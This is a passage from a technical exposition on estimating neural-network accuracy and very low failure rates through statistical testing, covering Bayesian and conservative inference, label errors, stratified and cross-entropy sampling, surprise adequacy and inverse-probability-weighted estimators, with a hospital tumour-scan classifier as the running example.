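
This interval contains the true accuracy in at least 95 percent of samples, whatever that accuracy is, but it is usually wider than necessary. For small samples, Brown and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is approximate but much more reliable than the usual one.

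In the Bayesian approach, testers describe what they believe about θ before the test by a probability distribution, the prior, and update it with the results. A Beta distribution is convenient because the update is simple addition. With a prior of Beta(a, b), s correct outputs and f mispredictions, the posterior distribution is

Beta(a + s, b + f).

Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every accuracy is equally likely. After 50 correct outputs, the posterior is Beta(51, 1), with a mean of 98.1 percent and a 95 percent interval from 93.0 to just under 100 percent. Given the prior, θ has a 95 percent probability of lying in this interval. For a confidence interval, the 95 percent instead describes how often the procedure would produce an interval containing θ over repeated samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian and Wilson intervals both came close to their nominal coverage even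 in small samples.

### Tests without a failure

A buyer who cares about safety usually wants an upper limit on the failure rate φ = 1 − θ and has no use for a lower one. If n independent tests produce no failure, the 95 percent limit is the value of φ at which such a run would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − φ)^n = 0.05, so φ is approximately 3/n.

Two hundred correct outputs in a row therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,400 with one failure.

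To have a fair chance of passing, the network must also be much more reliable than the claim requires. A network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass all 30,000 tests only 5 percent of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often would pass 74 percent of the time.

The limit is far weaker for rare kinds of input. Suppose 5 percent of the hospital's scans show a malignant tumour. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten of them, and diagnosing all ten correctly would be compatible with missing up to 26 percent of tumours. The overall figure of 1.5 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often the network makes the mistake the hospital fears most, missing a tumour. The hospital can deliberately sample more malignant cases if it can identify likely ones.

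### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation rules call for far lower failure rates, commonly one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years.

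Testing can't establish a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli consider a system with that probability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

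Their general formula for the expected test time is

D = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour of operation, t the length of the mission in hours, and P the permitted failure probability. A flight control system that handles ten inputs per second needs the full 1.14 million years if each test takes a tenth of a second. One that handles a single input per day would need only 1.32 years, because testers could run its inputs much faster than they arrive. Butler and Finelli concede that very reliable slow systems are testable in principle, but note that somebody must also determine whether each answer is right. For the hospital's network this is decisive. The network may process a scan in a fraction of a second, but a biopsy takes as long as it takes.

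When two networks are combined, multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates how often both fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version of a system makes a failure of the other more likely. If two networks are each wrong on 1 percent of inputs and fail independently, both are wrong on 1 in 10,000. If instead all their failures are among the hardest tenth of inputs, where each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 inputs, which is ten times as many.

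Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar verdict on failure-free operation by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure for some time therefore has an even chance of running for that long again. Even odds of surviving another 10⁹ hours require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior can shorten the test, but in one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for 1,000 hours must start with a belief close to that figure.

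A good record of past projects doesn't justify such a belief either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need an extremely low failure probability from the software. For example, British nuclear guidance of the time never assumed a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

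Later writers often cited that paper as setting a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny this in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its testers can gather. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A few thousand labels are easily enough to estimate accuracies of 90 or even 99 percent, which are typical for the networks in this field, but testing becomes difficult when a network has to be safe on its own.

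### Conservative Bayesian inference

A prior based on real evidence could reduce the number of tests, but few people can justify a complete distribution. An engineer may have grounds for 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target, but no opinion on how the remaining 10 percent is distributed. Completing the distribution with a standard prior, such as the uniform, adds unchecked assumptions that can dominate the result when tests produce few or no failures.

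Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part that the engineer can justify. It considers every prior distribution that agrees with this part and reports the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for a prior confidence c that φ is at most ε. The engineer wants to claim that φ is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

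c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n].

This result assumes a prior with only two possible failure rates. The favourable share c of the prior probability is at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target, because a run of successes raises that share least there. The remaining probability is just above p, where a run of successes is most likely among the rates that make the claim false.

Suppose the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the engineer wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. With 90 percent prior confidence that the target is met, about 830 failure-free tests are enough for 95 percent confidence in the claim, compared with about 3,000 without a prior. With only 10 percent prior confidence, the engineer needs about 5,700 tests, more than without a prior. No number of tests can support a claim stronger than the target, because the engineer has given no reason to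 believe the rate is any lower.

A failure can reverse the advantage. The least favourable prior then puts the share c on systems close to perfection, because they hardly ever fail and a single failure almost rules them out. In an example about autonomous vehicles with one fatal accident, Zhao and colleagues' method required more than three times as many miles as a uniform prior, despite 90 percent prior confidence that the target was met.

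The choice of prior can greatly change the number of tests needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many failure-free runs it takes to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also succeed. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the least favourable distribution within each range. The answer rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they draw the boundaries. The first answer is lower mostly because of the shape of the uniform prior, which people often choose to express ignorance.

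The conclusion still depends on the prior, and Salako and Muhammad accept that these partial beliefs "strongly influence the inference". Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, suggest deriving them from how developers built, trained and verified the network, for instance from mathematical bounds on its error, but leave much of this as an open problem. Expert confidence in general also warrants caution. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

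Ninety percent confidence in an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to defend for an image classifier expected to err on one input in a hundred. The method looks more useful for a whole system in which a simple mechanism, verifiable by ordinary means, catches the network's mistakes.

### Independent draws, an unchanged network and correct labels

All the formulas above assume that each test is an independent draw from the operational profile. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so intervals calculated from them as if they were are too narrow. Zhao, Banks and colleagues reported a belief that dependence between tests has a negligible effect when failures are rare. Salako and Muhammad later contradicted this, reporting that even small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian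 Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to drop the assumption, so testers can at least check how much their conclusion depends on it.

The network must also stay the same throughout testing. When a test of conventional software fails, programmers may fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing. In their example with the uniform prior, this raises the required total from 4,602 runs to 9,229. Retraining a neural network is more drastic than fixing a line of code because it can change the output for inputs unrelated to the failure, so even the earlier successes may no longer count.

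Finally, the labels must be correct. Suppose the hospital's network is right on 98 percent of scans, and doctors assign the wrong diagnosis to 3 percent, independently of the network's mistakes. With only two classes, a wrong label turns a correct output into an apparent misprediction and a misprediction into an apparent success. The expected share of apparently correct outputs is

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.951.

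The network seems to fail on 4.9 percent of scans, when it really fails on 2 percent. More labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the hospital knows the doctors' error rate e, perhaps because a panel has rechecked some diagnoses, it can calculate the true accuracy as (0.951 − e)/(1 − 2e), which gives 98 percent.

Labeling errors can also make the network seem more accurate than it is. A doctor who sees its output first may be inclined to agree with it. If doctors accept 30 percent of the network's mistakes and make no other errors, a network that is 98 percent accurate will appear to be 98.6 percent accurate.

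In tests for very low failure rates, label errors can easily outnumber real failures. With one wrong label in 1,000, a perfect network would appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests. If labellers overlook half of all mispredictions, 30,000 tests without a recorded failure support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 2 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing allows far more tests than before, so confidence in a result increasingly depends on whether testers can trust the procedure that decides which outputs are correct.

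For some systems, nobody can observe the correct answer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a vehicle brake when it classifies the planned manoeuvre as unsafe. Once the vehicle has braked, testers have to simulate the manoeuvre to determine whether it would have ended badly, so the label is no more reliable than the simulation.

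## Sampling by groups: stratification and cross-entropy sampling

Suppose a network is highly confident about 900 of the 1,000 inputs in an operational dataset and wrong on 1 percent of those 900. It has low confidence on the other 100 and is wrong on 40 percent of them. Its accuracy on the whole dataset is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 95.1 percent.

A simple random sample of 100 inputs contains ten low-confidence ones on average, but the number varies. With five of them, the expected share of correct outputs is 97.1 percent, and with fifteen it is 93.2 percent. Testers can avoid this variation with stratified sampling, because they know without any labels that exactly a tenth of the dataset has low confidence. They divide the dataset into groups, or strata, take a random sample from each, and weight the results by the sizes of the strata.

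### How grouping reduces the error

The law of total variance gives the size of the gain. If Z is the stratum of a random input, then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]).

The first term is the average variance within the strata, and the second is the variance between their accuracies. Let P_j be the share of the dataset in stratum j and θ_j the network's accuracy there. With k strata, the law becomes

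θ(1 − θ) = [P₁θ₁(1 − θ₁) + … + P_kθ_k(1 − θ_k)] + [P₁(θ₁ − θ)² + … + P_k(θ_k − θ)²].

In the example, this is 0.0466 = 0.0329 + 0.0137. Both terms contribute to the error of simple random sampling. If testers instead sample each stratum in proportion to its size, the second term drops out and the variance falls by 29 percent.

The gain depends on how much the strata differ in accuracy. If the network were right on everything in some strata and wrong on everything in the others, one label per stratum would be enough. If all strata had the same accuracy, stratifying would not help. Li and colleagues see the same idea in the testing of ordinary programs, where testers try to run every part of the code because inputs that use the same part tend to succeed or fail together. A neural network has no such visible parts, so testers need another way to group inputs.

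### Dividing the labels among the strata

If θ̂_j is the share of correct outputs among the n_j labelled inputs from stratum j, the stratified estimate is

θ̂ = P₁θ̂₁ + … + P_kθ̂_k.

Suppose testers label 65 high-confidence inputs and find one error, then label 35 low-confidence inputs and find 14. The plain share of correct outputs is 85 percent, which is far too low because the sample contains too many difficult inputs. The stratified estimate is 0.9 × 64/65 + 0.1 × 21/35, or 94.6 percent. It is unbiased if testers choose at random within each stratum and fix the numbers of labels in advance. Its variance is

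Var(θ̂) = P₁²σ₁²/n₁ + … + P_k²σ_k²/n_k, with σ_j² = θ_j(1 − θ_j).

Under proportional allocation, n_j = P_j × n, and the variance is the within-strata term divided by n. Apart from small effects of rounding and sampling without replacement, this variance is no higher than under simple random sampling, even if testers choose the strata badly.

Neyman allocation goes further and gives more labels to strata where the outcome is harder to predict. One more label in stratum j lowers the variance by about P_j²σ_j²/n_j². If this figure were higher in one stratum than in another, testers could gain by moving a label, so at the best allocation it is equal everywhere. That requires

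n_j = n × P_jσ_j / (P₁σ₁ + … + P_kσ_k).

In the example, P_jσ_j is 0.0895 for the high-confidence inputs and 0.0490 for the others, which gives about 65 and 35 labels.

| Method | High- and low-confidence labels | Standard error | Random labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 90 and 10, varying | 2.2 points | 100 |
| Proportional allocation | 90 and 10 | 1.8 points | 142 |
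| Neyman allocation | 65 and 35 | 1.4 points | 243 |

These figures leave out the correction for sampling without replacement, which would lower all three standard errors a little.

Neyman allocation requires σ_j, which depends on the accuracy in each stratum, and testers don't know that accuracy before they start. They can label a pilot sample first, or they can guess σ_j from an auxiliary variable, such as the network's confidence, that they can compute for every input without its label. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues form ten strata by clustering the values of such a variable and use its standard deviation within each stratum in place of σ_j. This is risky because if every input in a stratum has a confidence of 0.5, the standard deviation of the confidence is zero and the stratum gets no labels, although the network may be wrong on half of its inputs.

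Gradient-based sampling learns the allocation during testing. After each label, testers choose the stratum with the largest value of

P_j² V̂_j / (n_j + 1)²,

where V̂_j is the variance they have estimated from the labels in stratum j so far. Suppose they have labelled ten inputs from each of the two strata in the example, and their variance estimates happen to be exact. They would then label only high-confidence inputs until they had 20 of them, and afterwards label about 1.8 high-confidence inputs for every low-confidence one, which is the Neyman ratio.

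A stratum with no failures so far has an estimated variance of zero, so the rule would never return to it. Testers can prevent this by adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each stratum's results when they compute V̂_j. Guerriero and colleagues describe the final estimate as unbiased, but the usual proof requires that the number of labels in a stratum not depend on the results there. As an extreme example, suppose testers label one input from a stratum and label a second only if the network got the first one wrong. If the true accuracy is 90 percent, the estimate is 100 percent nine times out of ten and averages 45 percent otherwise, so its overall average is 94.5 percent. The bias should be much smaller when every stratum has many labels. The hospital would also have to wait for one biopsy result before it knew which scan to investigate next.

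Rare failures make the usual margin of error unreliable here too. The margin based on the true standard error is ±2.7 percentage points. In the example with one error in 65 and 14 in 35, the estimated margin is about ±3.2 points, but it shrinks to about ±1.6 points when the 65 high-confidence inputs contain no errors, which happens in about 52 percent of samples.

Stratification can be especially useful for measuring performance on a rare class. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies paragraphs about wages in a collection where most are about something else. In 1,000 simulations of a similarly unbalanced task, the variance of the estimated recall (the share of relevant items that the classifier finds) was almost three times as large with random sampling as with 60 inputs from each of ten strata.

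### Auxiliary variables from the network's output

Stratification needs an auxiliary variable that goes with mispredictions. The cheapest ones use the probabilities p₁, …, p_K that a classifier assigns to its K classes:

- Confidence is max p_i, which is low when the network is unsure.
- Entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K). It is high when the probability is spread over many classes.
- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. A small margin means that a slight change to the input could change the label.
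- DeepGini is 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, explain the last of these with a bag that holds the classes in the proportions the network assigns to them. The DeepGini score is the probability that two random draws from the bag, with replacement, give different classes. The score is 0.5 when the network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.18 when it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. They used the score to put likely mispredictions first in a queue for labelling. For one network on MNIST, their ordering scored 0.984 on a scale where 1 is the best possible order.

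With two classes, all four variables put the inputs in the same order of risk, so it makes no difference which one the hospital uses to rank its scans as benign or malignant. With more classes they can disagree:

| Probabilities | Chance of error if they are right | Confidence | Entropy | Margin | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
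| 0.6, and 0.01 for each of 40 classes | 40% | 0.6 | 2.15 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Entropy and DeepGini both rank the last input as the riskiest, although the first is more likely to be misclassified. The margin makes the last input look fairly safe because no other class has a probability close to that of the predicted class, yet there is a 40 percent chance that one of the other classes is correct.

Confidence has no such problem if the probabilities are right, but they often aren't. If somebody swapped the labels for 8 and 0 in a network's training data, the network will confidently call a zero an eight. The other three variables fail in the same way because they depend on the same probabilities.

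### Surprise and reconstruction error

Other variables measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for each input x as a list of numbers a(x), called the activation trace, and compare it with the traces of the training inputs.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) applies kernel density estimation to the traces of the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. If f̂ is the resulting density, then

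LSA(x) = −log f̂(a(x)),

so an input with an unusual trace gets a high value. The choice of layer matters a great deal. When Kim and colleagues tried to detect adversarial images of digits, LSA from the last hidden layer rated images made by one attack as less surprising than ordinary ones. As a detector it scored 38 percent, where guessing would score 50, while LSA from each of three earlier layers scored over 99 percent.

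Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) measures closeness to a boundary between classes. Let x_a be the training input with the nearest trace in the class that the network predicts for x, and let x_b be the training input nearest to x_a from any other class. Then

DSA(x) = distance(a(x), a(x_a)) / distance(a(x_a), a(x_b)).

If x is 2 units from x_a, and x_a is 10 units from x_b, DSA is 0.2. Some later papers, including *DeepSample*, measure the second distance from x itself. DSA works only for classification. Guerriero and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that DSA misleads when an input closely resembles many training inputs but has a different correct label. DSA is then low even though the network is probably wrong. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) adds that a single odd training example can make a strange input near it look familiar.

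Both measures are slow on large training sets because they compare each new input with all the stored traces. Mahalanobis surprise (MDSA) needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the traces in the predicted class:

MDSA(x) = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ).

This is the squared distance from the centre of the class, scaled by how much the class normally varies in each direction. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*. They used its square root, which puts the inputs in the same order. They wanted to assess a Hyundai network that labels every pixel of a road scene, and people must colour in each object by hand to label images for this task. They expected noisy results for the class "void", because it covered everything outside the road and had no consistent features. The centre of such a class may resemble none of its members,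 so a small distance from it means little.

Reconstruction error needs no access to the network under test. Testers train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild images, and compute the average squared difference between each image x and its rebuilt version x′:

ε(x) = (1/M) × [(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (x_M − x′_M)²],

where M is the number of pixel values. The autoencoder should rebuild familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. But the error also depends on how much fine detail an image has. A sunny road lined with trees is hard to rebuild and easy to steer along, while a road in thick fog may be the reverse. For networks that predict steering angles, Guerriero and colleagues found that LSA was the more useful variable.

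Evidence that surprise is associated with mispredictions is mixed. Kim and colleagues found in 2018 that accuracy was lower on more surprising images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Much of the other evidence comes from tests of how well surprise detects altered images, and Weiss and colleagues note that these tests do not depend on whether the network classifies those images correctly. They also trained the same network 100 times on the same data, and the detection score of LSA ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Li and colleagues formed strata by surprise instead of confidence and found this ineffective. However, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, report that for language models that classify program code, variables based on internal representations were more robust for estimating accuracy, while those based on output probabilities were better for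 finding failures early.

Testers can also combine variables. In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues rescaled DSA to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied the confidence C by 1 − DSA, so an input with a confidence of 0.9 and a rescaled DSA of 0.5 gets 0.45. They treated the product as the probability of a correct output, which is hard to justify because the rescaled DSA is not a probability. Using the product only to rank inputs is safer.

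### Confidence strata when the network does not fit its data

Li and colleagues tested stratification by confidence on MNIST. They put the 80 percent of images with the highest confidence into one stratum, the next 10 percent into a second and the lowest 10 percent into a third. After pilot experiments, they gave these strata 20, 40 and 40 percent of the labels.

For three networks trained on correct labels, the variance was 0.198 to 0.379 times that of simple random sampling. Other networks were trained on data in which the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0, had been swapped, and were tested on correctly labelled images. For these networks, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of simple random sampling, so testers would have needed about three or four times as many labels for the same precision.

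Most of this loss comes from the allocation of labels. If failures were equally common in all three strata, the variance relative to random sampling would be

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25,

which is in the middle of the observed range. With so few labels in the largest stratum, its error dominates the estimate. Under proportional allocation, the same strata would have done about as well as random sampling even with useless confidence values. Li and colleagues acknowledge that proportional allocation is safe, but did not report results for it. Their experiment is therefore a strong argument against trusting confidence when dividing up the labels, and a much weaker one against using it to form strata.

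### Cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues' own method, cross-entropy sampling (CES), uses the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer instead of confidence. The network computes its final answer directly from these outputs, so they should be closely related to whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues also expect them to remain informative when the data change, because developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only the output layer.

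Cross-entropy sampling (CES) divides the output range of each neuron into 20 equal sections and describes each input by the section each neuron's output falls into. With 100 neurons there are 20^100 possible patterns, so testers can't treat each pattern as a stratum. CES instead looks for a set of n inputs in which the patterns occur about as often as in the whole operational dataset.

Let P_S(z) be the share of the operational dataset with pattern z and P_T(z) its share of the selected sample. CES tries to minimize the cross-entropy

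CE(T) = −Σ P_S(z) log P_T(z),

where the sum covers all patterns. This is lowest when the two sets of shares are equal. Take a single neuron with two sections that contain 70 and 30 percent of the dataset. A sample split 7 to 3 has a cross-entropy of 0.61, one split 5 to 5 has 0.69, and one split 9 to 1 has 0.76.

Hardly any pattern occurs twice, so Li and colleagues approximate. They treat the neurons as independent, compute the cross-entropy for each neuron separately and average over all m neurons:

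(1/m) × [CE₁(T) + … + CE_m(T)].

The algorithm then builds the sample greedily:

1. Choose 30 inputs at random.
2. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs from the operational dataset.
3. Add the group that gives the lowest average cross-entropy together with the inputs already chosen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sample has n inputs.

People then label the sample, and the estimate is the unweighted share of correct outputs. Unlike gradient-based sampling, CES uses no labels during selection, so the hospital could send all its chosen scans for diagnosis at once. CES also works for regression. Choosing 100 inputs took 8 seconds for a small network on MNIST and 7 minutes for VGG-19 on ImageNet, a negligible amount of time compared with a biopsy.

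Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments. In the first 16, they repeated each method 50 times at each of 30 label budgets. In the last four, they chose 30 inputs from a dataset of 100 or 50 from a dataset of 300.

| Operational data | Experiments | Variance of CES relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.588 to 0.708 |
| MNIST, training labels swapped | 3 | 0.380 to 0.499 |
| Driving images | 2 | 0.588 to 0.592 |
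| Driving images, partly covered or with altered light | 4 | 0.375 to 0.526 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0.471 to 0.567 |
| ImageNet at low resolution | 2 | 0.436 to 0.470 |
| Small sets of digits or driving images | 4 | 0.375 to 0.594 |

A ratio of 0.5 means that CES needs about half as many labels as random sampling. CES beat random sampling on average in every experiment, and its advantage was usually larger when the operational data differed from the training data. The smallest gain was for a digit network that was 98.7 percent accurate. Li and colleagues suggest switching to confidence strata in such cases, but testers would first have to know that the accuracy was so high.

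CES reduces the variance in the swapped-label experiment because the errors are concentrated in two digits. About a fifth of the MNIST test images are 8s and 0s, and a network that has learned these two labels the wrong way round gets nearly all of them wrong. A sample with the right proportion of each digit therefore has nearly the right proportion of errors, and CES can select such a sample because the last hidden layer distinguishes the digits well. Testers could use the digits more directly by making each predicted digit a stratum. If the network were wrong on nearly everything it called 8 or 0 and 98.7 percent accurate on the rest, proportional allocation would cut the variance to roughly 8 percent of random sampling's, compared with 50 percent for CES in that experiment.

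### The bias of cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues argue that the CES estimate is unbiased because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each pattern, weighted by how often each pattern occurs. This would justify using the proportion of correct outputs in the sample as the estimate if each pattern had the same share in the sample as in the dataset and testers chose at random among inputs with the same pattern, but CES meets neither condition.

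An example with one neuron shows how optimizing the sample can bias the estimate. Suppose 10 percent of inputs fall into the neuron's upper section, and the network is wrong on exactly those, so its accuracy is 90 percent. With five labels, the sample with the lowest cross-entropy has one input from the upper section and four from the lower. A perfect optimizer would choose such a sample every time, so the estimate would always be 80 percent. Weighting the lower section by 0.9 and the upper by 0.1, as in stratified sampling, would give the correct 90 percent from the same five labels, but CES does not use these weights.

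Another problem is that matching one neuron at a time ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons are each active on half of the inputs, and they agree on 80 percent of inputs. If the network fails exactly when they disagree, its accuracy is 80 percent. A sample containing only disagreements, half with the first neuron active and half with the second, would match how often each neuron is active but give an accuracy estimate of zero. The algorithm is unlikely to pick such an extreme sample, but its objective has the same value for this sample as for a representative one.

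The later experiments in *DeepSample* provide a check on real networks. Guerriero and colleagues drew 30 samples for each of three networks on each collection of images and counted the mispredictions. A plain average is unbiased only if the samples contain, on average, the same share of mispredictions as the dataset.

| Images | Labels | Mispredictions expected | Found by random sampling | Found by CES |
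|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 15.6 |
| MNIST | 800 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 225.1 | 227.6 | 216.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 313.3 | 315.0 | 270.5 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, CES found too few mispredictions, so it overestimated accuracy by about 4 percentage points with 200 labels and 5 points with 800. Chance can't plausibly explain this, since the average number of mispredictions across 90 random samples of 800 should be within about three of the expected 313. For one of the three networks, the typical error of CES was larger with 800 labels than with 50.

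The gains CES showed in the 2019 experiments already reflect any bias, because Li and colleagues measured squared distances from the true accuracy. They also report that its advantage held with up to 2,500 labels in an additional experiment. But a tester with a new network cannot know whether the bias will be negligible, as it may have been in those experiments, or several points, as it was on CIFAR-100. The formulas for margins of error assume random selection, so they don't apply to CES, and a single CES sample gives no reliable indication of its own precision.

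Two other methods select representative inputs but don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. PACE divides the inputs into clusters and labels representatives of each, which *LaF* (2022) describes as inputs from the cluster centres. DeepReduce first picks inputs that activate many different neurons, then adds others to bring the sample's distribution closer to that of the whole dataset. Guerriero and colleagues point out that neither method's estimate is certain to approach the true accuracy as more inputs are labelled. If the network is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 inputs in a cluster, and all 50 lie near the cluster's edge, labelling only inputs near the centre will make the cluster look free of errors. Testers can avoid this bias by using the clusters as strata, choosing inputs at random within each one and weighting the results by cluster size.

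## Sampling likely errors and correcting for it with weights

LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, misclassifies 132 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, for an accuracy of 98.68 percent. A random sample of 200 images contains only two or three of these errors on average. In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues called this weakness the imitation bias of operational testing.

Mispredictions are fairly easy to find. In one experiment that sampled mostly images on which LeNet-5 had low confidence, about 65 of every 200 were mispredictions. But the share of correct outputs in such a sample, 67 percent, underestimates the true accuracy by 31 points. To correct for this, testers must draw inputs at random with known probabilities and give less weight to the inputs they were more likely to draw. Stratified sampling sets the probabilities and weights by group, while most of the methods below give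 each input its own probability.

### Three weighted estimators

Let z_i be 1 if the network mispredicts input i and 0 otherwise. The failure rate on the operational dataset is then

φ_N = (1/N) × (z₁ + … + z_N) = 1 − θ_N.

Suppose testers make n independent draws, each of which picks input i with probability π_i. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator divides each outcome by its probability:

φ̂_HH = (1/n) × Σ z_i/(Nπ_i),

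where the sum covers the n draws. Under simple random sampling, π_i is 1/N, every weight 1/(Nπ_i) is 1, and the formula gives the ordinary share of mispredictions. An input with ten times that probability gets a weight of 0.1.

A single draw yields z_i/(Nπ_i) with probability π_i, so its expected value is

π₁ × z₁/(Nπ₁) + … + π_N × z_N/(Nπ_N) = φ_N.

The probabilities cancel whatever their values, as long as every mispredicted input has a nonzero probability. The average of n draws has the same expected value as a single draw, so the estimator is unbiased.

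The Horvitz–Thompson estimator also works for sampling without replacement. It uses the inclusion probability p_i, the chance that input i ends up anywhere in the sample:

φ̂_HT = (1/N) × Σ z_i/p_i,

where the sum covers the inputs in the sample. Input i contributes z_i/p_i with probability p_i and nothing otherwise, which averages z_i. The expected sum is therefore the number of mispredictions in the dataset, and this estimator is unbiased too.

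An unbiased estimator can still be useless. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu that shows this. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, a typical one, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the others. If Sambo is chosen, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of his weight. If Jumbo, the biggest elephant, is chosen, the estimate is 4,900 times his weight. The possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the correct total, but none is close to it.

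The Hájek or self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of N:

φ̂_Hájek = Σ(z_i/p_i) / Σ(1/p_i).

For a sample of one elephant, this gives that elephant's weight as the average, so multiplying by 50 reproduces the owner's method. The estimate always lies between 0 and 100 percent, which the other two estimators do not guarantee. However, it is generally biased, because the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) used a self-normalised estimator to test classifiers in *Active Risk Estimation*. They point out that its squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and its variance only in proportion to 1/n, so with enough labels the bias adds little to the error.

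According to Datta and Polson, self-normalising helps most when units with large values have small inclusion probabilities, as with Jumbo. Testers who sample likely mispredictions aim for the opposite, a high inclusion probability wherever z_i is 1. If they succeed, the unnormalised estimators can be more precise.

### Drawing in proportion to an auxiliary variable

Simple unequal probability sampling (SUPS), one of the methods in *DeepSample*, makes each input's probability proportional to an auxiliary variable χ:

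π_i = χ_i / (χ₁ + … + χ_N).

If χ is 1 minus the confidence, an input with a confidence of 0.6 is 40 times as likely to be drawn as one with a confidence of 0.99. SUPS samples with replacement and uses the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

Take again a dataset of 1,000 inputs in which the network is wrong on 1 percent of the 900 high-confidence inputs and 40 percent of the 100 low-confidence ones. Suppose that χ is exactly equal to these failure probabilities. With 100 labels, the designs compare as follows:

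| How testers draw the inputs | Mispredictions found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally likely | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| In proportion to the failure probability (SUPS) | 32.8 | 2.2 points |
| In proportion to its square root | 17.1 | 1.5 points |
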